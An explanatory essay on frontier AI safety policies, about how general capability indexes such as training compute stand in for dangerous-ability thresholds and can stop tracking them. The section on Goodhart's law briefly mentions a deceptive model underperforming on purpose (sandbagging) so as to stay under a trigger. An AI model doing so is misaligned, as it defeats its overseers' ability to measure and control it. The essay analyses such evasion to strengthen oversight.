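# When general AI capability scores stop tracking the abilities that safety thresholds depend on

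## Safety thresholds and the numbers used in their place

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer commits to taking certain precautions once its models acquire certain dangerous abilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

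Lawmakers have since built on these documents, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, contains a similar requirement. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show they comply with the AI Act, and signatories commit to defining risk tiers by measurable capabilities.

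Such a policy or law depends on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which someone has to act. Examples of dangerous abilities are building working exploits for software flaws and automating AI research. Developers state most thresholds in words, but a decision about a particular model requires evidence, and direct evidence about a dangerous ability is slow and expensive to gather. Companies and lawmakers therefore often rely on a single number for a model's overall capability, such as the amount of computation used to train it. That number can still look normal after its relation to the dangerous ability has changed.

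### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a chemical and biological weapons threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans automated filters, access controls for trusted users and protections against model theft for models past that threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version was stricter on paper, with Anthropic promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

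OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws and build exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

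Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set one, the company works out how a model could plausibly cause such harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to significant but lesser risks at lower levels of ability.

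OpenAI's model Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then monitored all use of Astra with tools, required the strictest security for research work involving the model, and halted many training and testing jobs until they met the new standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 further evidence had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections. It had meanwhile announced that it would revise the framework, but it applied the April 2025 threshold to Astra.

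OpenAI uses several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. It can follow these with what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because better tools and techniques for using a model keep appearing after its release.

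### How few thresholds come with a number

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored each of the twelve policies against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best provision any company had on each criterion would have scored 54%.

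The results on thresholds were worse than those overall figures suggest. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. A typical policy set its threshold at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without defining how much uplift is meaningful. Scores were higher for thresholds described in words, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each earning 50%. Reluctance to commit may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes thresholds, the combined best practice of all twelve companies scored only 39%, the lowest figure for any of the four parts. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that the industry lacks both robust methods and the will to adopt the ones it has.

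The thresholds were also weakly linked to tests. Seven companies scored 10% or less for committing to test at regular intervals. Five scored zero for explaining how their effort to draw out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, compares with a real attacker's. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

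These scores are based only on written policies. The assessors did not look at model cards or internal practice, and a company may test far more than its policy promises, or less. The assessors also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, but the new version changes little on this point. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in any detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This vagueness matters more now that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

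A few thresholds do contain numbers, including OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which the assessors singled out. One way to meet it is for a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar clause, which applies if progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold.

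Both clauses specify a precise rate of progress, but neither can be applied until someone chooses a scale of overall ability on which to measure "equivalent progress" or a doubling of aggregate capabilities. Two of the most exact thresholds that developers have written therefore depend on a general measure of capability.

### The stages of training and the four general indexes

The source of such a measure depends on how developers build a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and a model that gets more computation at this stage can often solve harder problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring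 rule, so people can compare different models' results.

A general index is any single number that people use to express how capable a model is overall. There are four main kinds.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).
- Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, at a point before post-training begins, so a lower figure is better.
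- A preference rating, often called an Elo score after the system used in chess, comes from people's choices between two models' answers to the same request.
- A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

People use these numbers for practical reasons. A thorough evaluation of biological ability may need a laboratory and a team of specialists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use because it had to budget for it. Training compute is available before the run starts and pretraining loss while it is under way, but a preference rating or a composite index requires a model that can already answer questions. An index also puts models from different companies on a common scale. Loss can be compared across companies too, though this takes some care. Numerical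 thresholds also leave less room for argument, since whether a training run exceeded a stated number of operations is a matter of accounting, while two honest experts can disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" a novice.

A trigger is the measured value at which a duty begins. The measure may be a direct test of the dangerous ability, but it is often a general index or a looser judgement of the same kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points that developers can define by training compute, among other things. The Korean company Naver, in the policy that SaferAI assessed, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic promises a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

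Google DeepMind gives the fullest account of how this works. It normally carries out a full assessment of critical capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has changed materially by looking at characteristics such as its size and its performance on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-ability tests. If the change looks small, it need not repeat the full assessment. This is a sensible way to limit expensive testing, but it means that a general score, which measures something else, can help determine whether anyone fully measures the dangerous ability.

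### Decoupling

Decoupling occurs when the relation between a general index and a dangerous ability changes, so that the same score no longer implies the same ability. Suppose a company finds that none of its models with a composite score below 150 can build a working exploit, so it sets its trigger for full cyber testing at 150. It then changes its post-training to reward the next model heavily for finding flaws in code. The new model can build exploits but scores 145, which is below the trigger. The score still correctly summarises performance on the benchmarks in the index, but most of those benchmarks have nothing to do with exploits, and the company can no longer use the score to infer whether a model can build them.

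This is why decoupling gives no warning signs. A broken benchmark usually does, such as repeated runs that disagree or absurd results from a scoring bug. Here nothing in the index has gone wrong, so the company could rerun every benchmark and audit all the scoring code without finding a fault. Only a direct measurement of the dangerous ability would show the change, and the company decided not to make one because it found the score of 145 reassuring.

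A model can also be less dangerous than its general score suggests, for example if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The developer may then take unnecessary precautions, which is wasteful but not a safety failure.

Decoupling is easy to confuse with ordinary measurement noise. Any test result varies a little from one run to the next, and two models with the same general score will rarely have exactly the same skill at any one task. A model's residual is how far its measured dangerous ability lies above or below what its general index predicts. As long as the old relation holds, residuals scatter around zero. After decoupling, they centre somewhere else, at least for models built in the new way. A longer test or a few repeated runs will average out much of the noise but won't correct for decoupling, and a more precise index score will only make people more confident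 in the wrong conclusion. A single large residual could come from either noise or decoupling, and a company that has just changed its training methods may have only one model to test.

A threshold can also be in the wrong place from the start. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold for cyber depends on a model "automating" attacks, though models might enormously strengthen human attackers well before that point, and that the Critical threshold seems extremely high. If the post is right, even perfect measurement would not have fixed the problem. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method would miss such an error, because a company could score well for having clear thresholds while setting them too high to catch dangerous abilities before deployment.

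After decoupling, moving a badly placed threshold is no longer enough to fix it. Google DeepMind already allows for something like this kind of move with its "alert thresholds", early-warning points that it can adjust when progress is so fast that the safety margin no longer looks adequate. If the company in the example lowered its trigger from 150 to 140, it would catch the model that scored 145, but it would have no grounds for thinking that the next model to score 135 is safe. Before choosing a new trigger, it would have to test the dangerous ability directly in models trained the new way and find out how index scores now relate to that ability.

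## Deciding what a number must predict and how often it may miss

If a company reports that its model scored 145 on a capability index, nobody can call the model safe or unsafe until someone states what a score of 145 implies, for which ability, and with what confidence. Anyone writing a trigger should therefore start by writing that implication down. A usable version might read: "If a model built with our current training methods scores below 143 on version 2 of this index, the chance that it can pass our exploit-building test is at most 5%. We will check this again in six months."

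Mentioning training methods limits the claim to models like those the company has already tested. The version number matters because publishers revise their indexes. The named test lets an auditor check the claim, and the date stops people from relying on it long after the evidence is obsolete.

### Four roles for a number

How often a number may be wrong depends on what people do with it. The least demanding use is screening, where a high score leads to closer testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies some way behind the leaders, uses scores this way. The company lists threshold scores on general benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and programming, and on easy-to-run tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. A model that reaches any of these thresholds gets much more thorough testing. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary round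 of that testing, for which the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. If the screen misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the tests that would have revealed the danger.

A low score can also serve as rule-out evidence, a reason to conclude that a model is below a capability threshold. The EU Code lets a company skip parts of the full assessment, including the evaluation by independent outsiders, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on light benchmarks of both general and risk-specific ability. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A false alarm here means doing the full assessment.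 A miss is worse here than in a screen, because the exemption also removes outsiders who might have noticed the mistake. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover uncertainty but does not specify a width.

A law can use a number to decide which developers have duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A miss leaves a dangerous model outside those rules, and the regulator may not know about the model. A false alarm burdens the developer of a harmless model, often a small developer, and wastes the regulator's time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the Act provides ways to correct both errors. A developer above the line can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission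 can add a model below the line on other grounds, such as its number of users.

The most demanding use of a number is as a hard limit, which developers may not pass until they have met some condition. A false alarm can stop useful work for months. A miss means that a dangerous model exists before its developer has protections ready, and someone can steal it even if the company never releases it. METR's template includes a halt to development, but the halt depends on tests of dangerous abilities and on the company's security, not on a general score.

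Heim and Koessler propose a rule that covers all four roles. The cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. They would use training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. By the same rule, a general index is a poor basis for a hard limit unless more direct evidence supports it.

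### Calculating the trigger

A simple statistical model turns the tolerated chance of a miss into a trigger:

h = a + b·s + e

Here s is a model's index score and h is its dangerous ability, as measured by a direct test. The constant a is the predicted ability at an index score of zero, and b is the predicted increase in ability for each extra index point. The model's residual is e. Residuals average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures their typical size.

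Call the dangerous level H. A model with score s is over the line when e is greater than H − a − b·s. If residuals follow the normal bell curve, the chance of that is

1 − Φ((H − a − b·s)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. Setting this chance equal to the tolerated one and solving for s gives the trigger, T:

T = (H − a − z·σ)/b

The multiplier z depends only on the chance of a miss you accept, and is 1.64 for a 5% chance. Factory inspectors do the same calculation when they decide whether a part meets its specification. The JCGM, an international committee that writes measurement guides, calls the gap between the real limit and the working limit a guard band (JCGM, 2012).

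As a hypothetical example, let b = 1 and σ = 4, and suppose the average model reaches the dangerous level at an index score of 150. With a 5% tolerance, the trigger is 150 − 1.64 × 4, or about 143.4.

| Tolerated chance of a miss | z | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 146.6 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 144.9 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 143.4 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 140.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 137.6 |

A low trigger causes false alarms. Of the models that score right at 143.4, nineteen in twenty are harmless, and the company tests them all. If it raised the trigger, it would have fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous models. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs an index that follows the dangerous ability more closely, which would make σ smaller.

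Sometimes the guard band belongs above the limit rather than below it. In JCGM's example, police with a radar gun accurate to about 2% want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h before issuing a ticket, so they should wait for a reading of 107 km/h. Likewise, a regulator who wants to be 95% sure that a model is dangerous before stopping its development would have to wait for a score of about 156.6 in the constructed example. A score between 143.4 and 156.6 is not enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, so someone has to test the ability directly.

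The 5% also applies only to a model right at the trigger. At a score of 135 the chance of a miss is below one in 10,000, so the error rate across all models depends on their scores. If developers stop just short of the trigger to avoid a duty, each model has nearly the full 5% chance of a miss. With ten such models and independent residuals, the chance that at least one is over the line is about 40%.

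*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends deciding first how much risk of harm is acceptable and using that to help set capability thresholds. The same reasoning can guide the choice of a miss rate. Suppose full testing costs $1 million and a catastrophe costs $1 billion, both invented figures. If every missed model led to a catastrophe, testing would be worth its cost whenever the chance that a model was dangerous exceeded 0.1%, and the trigger would belong at 137.6. If only one missed model in a hundred did, the break-even chance would be 10% and the trigger 144.9. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the assumed chance that a missed model leads to a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. The paper calls current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and says they should inform decisions without determining them.

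The company also has to estimate σ, usually from a few models. In a JCGM example with ten test samples, the multiplier for 5% rises from 1.64 to 1.83. Using that multiplier would lower the trigger to about 142.7, and it should be slightly lower still because a and b are also estimates.

### Five ways the relation can change

Now suppose that new training methods add dangerous ability equivalent to 3 index points a year, that the index does not capture this increase, and that the company leaves its trigger at 143.4. The margin between a model just under the trigger and the dangerous level shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.6 after one year and 0.6 after two. The chance that such a model has reached the dangerous level rises from 5% to about 18%, then 44%. A company that expected this drift and reviewed its trigger once a year could start at 140.4, which would keep the chance within 5% until the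 review. But it can learn the rate of drift only by testing the dangerous ability directly.

In the formula, that drift is a rise in *a*, which makes every model more dangerous at the same score. A change in *b* is harder to spot because weaker models, which are cheaper to test, can still fit the old relation. Suppose each index point above 130 starts to bring 1.5 points of ability instead of 1. The average model then reaches the dangerous level at about 143.3, so a model just under the old trigger has an even chance of being dangerous.

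The spread σ can also grow while predictions stay right on average, for instance if developers specialise and models with the same overall score differ more in what they do well. If σ doubles to 8, the chance of a miss at the old trigger rises to about one in five, and the trigger should move down to 136.8. An auditor who checked only whether residuals still averaged zero would not detect the change.

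An index can also reach its ceiling. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. If the index in the constructed example cannot go above 142, no model will set off a trigger at 143.4.

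Finally, the publisher may redefine s by adding, dropping or reweighting benchmarks. If a revision lowers every score by 5 points and the company keeps its old trigger, a model scoring just below that trigger has about a 34% chance of being dangerous, even though no model has changed. This problem is the easiest to repair, because the company can rescore its old models on the new version and fit the relation again.

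### Goodhart's law, with and without gaming

People often explain failures like these by Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern in data tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and only some of them require anyone to aim at the number, so an index can fail even when nobody at the company is trying to game it.

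The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only that people select by an imperfect measure, because they then also select for its errors, even if nobody intends to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Some models fall just under a trigger because their index score happened to come out low, and they are more capable than the score suggests. This variant is also the easiest to correct, and a company that estimated a and b from scores with the same kind of error has already made most of the correction.

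In the extremal variant, scores move into a range where the old relation no longer holds. A straight line may have been too simple, with the error unnoticed in the middle of the range, or a different process may take over at the top. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selection for high scores pushes cases into that range, but ordinary progress is enough to do this when the score is used as a trigger. The newest models usually score higher than any before them, so a company is usually extrapolating when it applies a relation learned from older models. A changed b and an index at its ceiling are both examples of this variant.

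The causal variant requires someone to act on the score or on whatever produces it, but that person need not be acting in bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, the results may become less correlated, because the training changes a factor they share. Similarly, a developer that trains its model on benchmark-style questions may raise the index without making the model better at building exploits.

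Only the adversarial variant requires someone who knows how the regulator uses the number and has different goals. A safety trigger gives companies an incentive to score low. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could build models that do badly on the benchmarks but keep the underlying abilities. They also mention that a deceptive model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so the adversary could be the model itself.

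*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of this classification, doubts that the original law had anything to do with the regressional variant and finds "adversarial" too broad to be very useful. The breadth matters in practice because an adversary could change a, b or σ, and an auditor can't tell from the label which to measure again.

The harm from selection also depends on how often very large residuals occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when large gaps between a measure and the true goal are common enough, pushing the measure upward can make results on the goal worse. Large residuals are a problem for triggers too, because a margin based on the normal curve assumes they are very rare. In the constructed example, a 0.1% tolerance needs a margin of 12 points under the normal curve,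 but about 24 under a heavier-tailed curve with the same σ (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

Specialised models are an obvious source of large residuals. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a caveat from Epoch AI that narrow models may receive low scores on its index "despite being very capable within their domain", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same point about dangerous abilities. Under METR's template, a company that trains a model specially on chemical or biological data cannot use low benchmark scores to avoid closer testing.

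### Why a high correlation proves little

A company defending its index will probably cite a high correlation with the dangerous ability across all past models. That correlation can be accurate and still be weak evidence about models near the threshold.

Part of the problem is restricted range. Suppose the index scores of all past models have a standard deviation of 20 points, with b = 1 and σ = 4 as before. The correlation between index and ability is then about 0.98. Among only the models near the threshold, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, the relation and σ are unchanged, but the correlation is 0.60. The correlation across all models is high mostly because the index separates very weak models from very strong ones, which people can do without an index. A correlation also has no units, so it cannot be used to set a trigger. An auditor should ask for σ, in points, among models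 close to the threshold.

The other problem is a shared trend. Index scores and dangerous abilities have both risen as developers spent more on computing and improved their methods, so the two would correlate even if nothing else linked them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause. As an extreme case, suppose both quantities rise by 10 points a year for ten years, and each model deviates from the trend randomly and independently on the two measures, with a standard deviation of 4 points on each. The correlation across all models is again about 0.98, but among models released in the same year it is zero, so the index predicts dangerous abilities no better than the release year does.

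Evaluators can check whether the index predicts a dangerous skill, and not just general progress over time, by comparing models released at about the same time or by subtracting the time trend from both measures before correlating them. If little correlation remains, the index worked only because developers kept improving everything at once, and a company that puts most of its effort into one dangerous skill can release a model whose ability the index fails to predict.

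### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Doctors have had the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* explains why the reasoning behind the trial looked sound. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher rate of sudden death, and certain drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so the drugs were expected to save lives.

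The trial enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors and gave 755 of them one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and the other 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the investigators stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. Their risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high. Extra beats had been a warning sign in untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs did not make patients safer.

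The statistician Ross Prentice worked out the conditions a surrogate must meet to avoid this, which *Informed decision-making* states formally. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment a patient had doesn't improve the prediction. A treatment that changes the surrogate must also change the true risk.

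For a general index, the training method takes the place of the treatment. Add a term to the earlier formula:

h = a + b·s + c·Z + e

Z is 1 for models trained in a new way and 0 for the rest. Prentice's central condition requires c to be zero, which means that two models with the same score should be equally dangerous on average, however their developers trained them. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his standard very high and probably unrealistic, and it probably is for AI as well. A company can still estimate c and check whether its guard band is wide enough to cover it. In the constructed example, a c of 3 would have the same effect as a year of drift.

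The evidence available for AI differs from the evidence in CAST, which compared hundreds of people on the drugs with hundreds on a placebo. Nobody assigns training methods to frontier models at random, only a few models are ever near a given threshold, and developers may change their methods again before anyone has estimated c. Developers may also want to keep a score low to escape a regulation, whereas patients have no such reason to keep their count of extra heartbeats low. But cardiologists had to wait for people to die, while an AI company can often measure a dangerous ability within weeks if it is willing to pay for the tests.

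*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that some doctors extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Similarly, an index that fails to predict hacking ability may still predict ability in biology, so a company should estimate a, b and σ separately for each dangerous ability.

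## Testing a trigger based on training compute

Lawmakers rely on training compute more than on any other general index, and its drift is the easiest to quantify. In the formula from the previous section, let s be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, so a run of 10^26 operations has s = 26. Lawmakers who set a threshold at s = 26 implicitly assume that a, which sets how much ability to expect at a given s, will stay roughly the same.

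### What goes into the count

A developer can work out training compute from the model's design. For most language models the total is about

C = 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that work on each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Another method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 such chips busy for a year, and real training runs are slower.

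When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, there was no standard method for counting training compute. They did not think the details mattered much, because the compute used for frontier models was growing about fourfold a year. The choice of which activities to include matters more, and they would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance describes pretraining, and that other companies often fine-tune a model many times after its release, so including fine-tuning would mean recounting each time. Fine-tuning also added little to the total, usually around 1% of pretraining compute and rarely more than 14%.

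One of the EU AI Act's recitals, which guide interpretation, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in total training compute. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

Whether a law applies can depend on which computation counts as training compute. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on generating training text with an older model. Pretraining and reinforcement learning total 9.5 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. Including the synthetic text raises the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and puts the model over the threshold.

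A trigger based on training compute needs a separate rule for when one company modifies another's model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, the modifying company counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

### Where compute is a legal trigger

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers planning a larger training run had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the figure was 10^23, a rare case of a compute threshold aimed at one dangerous ability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

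The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

The 10^26 figure is still used in the United States, although the order is no longer in force. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on training data that Anthropic published in December. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with the frontier law that Illinois has enacted.

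### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Regulators need a first filter they can apply before a model exists, and training compute is one of the few measures available that early. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it because cloud providers know roughly how much computing a customer used and can confirm the amount without revealing how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

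A compute trigger is also harder to game than a benchmark because, with the same methods, training with fewer operations generally produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept that methods improve, but they regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion and expect the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly.

A training compute trigger serves mainly to pick out models for closer study. It can also justify some precautions on its own, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

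### How fast a fixed line erodes

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years to match an original run of 10^26 operations is

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t.

The table compares the sixfold estimate with the threefold gain that Anthropic assumes for a normal year in its policy's example.

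| Years since the line was drawn | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A sixfold annual gain is a drift of 0.78 a year on the logarithmic scale, so a trigger set at 26 should fall to about 25.2 after one year and 24.4 after two. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 needed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to match what 10^26 achieved when SB 53 became law in September 2025.

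Ho and colleagues inferred their rate from general benchmarks, and efficiency at building exploits may have improved faster or slower. Only developers who know the new methods benefit from the gain. A leading company that keeps its techniques secret may be well ahead of the average, while a developer working from published research may be behind it. The choice of rate also matters a great deal, since the two columns differ by a factor of eight after three years.

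Still, even the lower rate is fast for legislation. A legislature that reviews its threshold every two years, and wants it to be no weaker than intended by the next review, would have to start nine times lower if the rate is threefold a year and 36 times lower if it is sixfold.

### Operations that count for more than others

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold on a schedule to account for better pretraining, but Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argue that this would probably not be enough, because the training process has also changed. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Companies now use much more compute for reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems, and a computing operation used there can add far more ability than one used in pretraining.

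The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Under a rule that adds up all operations, that is an increase of about 20%. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, the compute it used would have been well below the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines.

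Epoch AI reports that the compute used for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon exceed pretraining compute in frontier models. That growth removes one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for leaving post-training out. It may also limit the problem. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reads OpenAI's published charts as showing poor returns from reinforcement learning at scale. By his estimate, a gain that takes 100 times more compute when running the model takes about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. If he is right, the gains that took little compute came early, and a developer who wants many more will have to use enough compute to trigger a law that counts reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate depends on a few curves for one family of models, though, and better training methods could change their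 slope.

Distillation opens a wider gap, because the compute that produced a model's abilities may have gone into training a different model. A developer trains a small "student" to imitate a large "teacher", and most counting rules leave out the teacher's training compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the original training compute. Modern frontier models may not compress so well, but distillation is common, and Meta used it to train its smaller Llama 4 models. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

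Synthetic data has a similar effect. About a quarter of the compute for Microsoft's phi-4 went into generating training text with a stronger model. Even the EU's rule, which counts compute used to generate synthetic data, does not clearly count compute used by models that filter data, write practice tasks or grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Finally, a developer can train a model with less compute and use more when running it, which a count of training compute would miss. This substitution appears to be inefficient. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that, on graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with about 10^25 reached with 111,000. The article calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but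 a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. Gains also levelled off past a certain number of tokens, so using more tokens could make up for only a limited shortfall in training compute.

### Most Claude models fell below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that "in many cases they used considerably less." Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If it leaves out teacher models and synthetic data, the total compute was higher.

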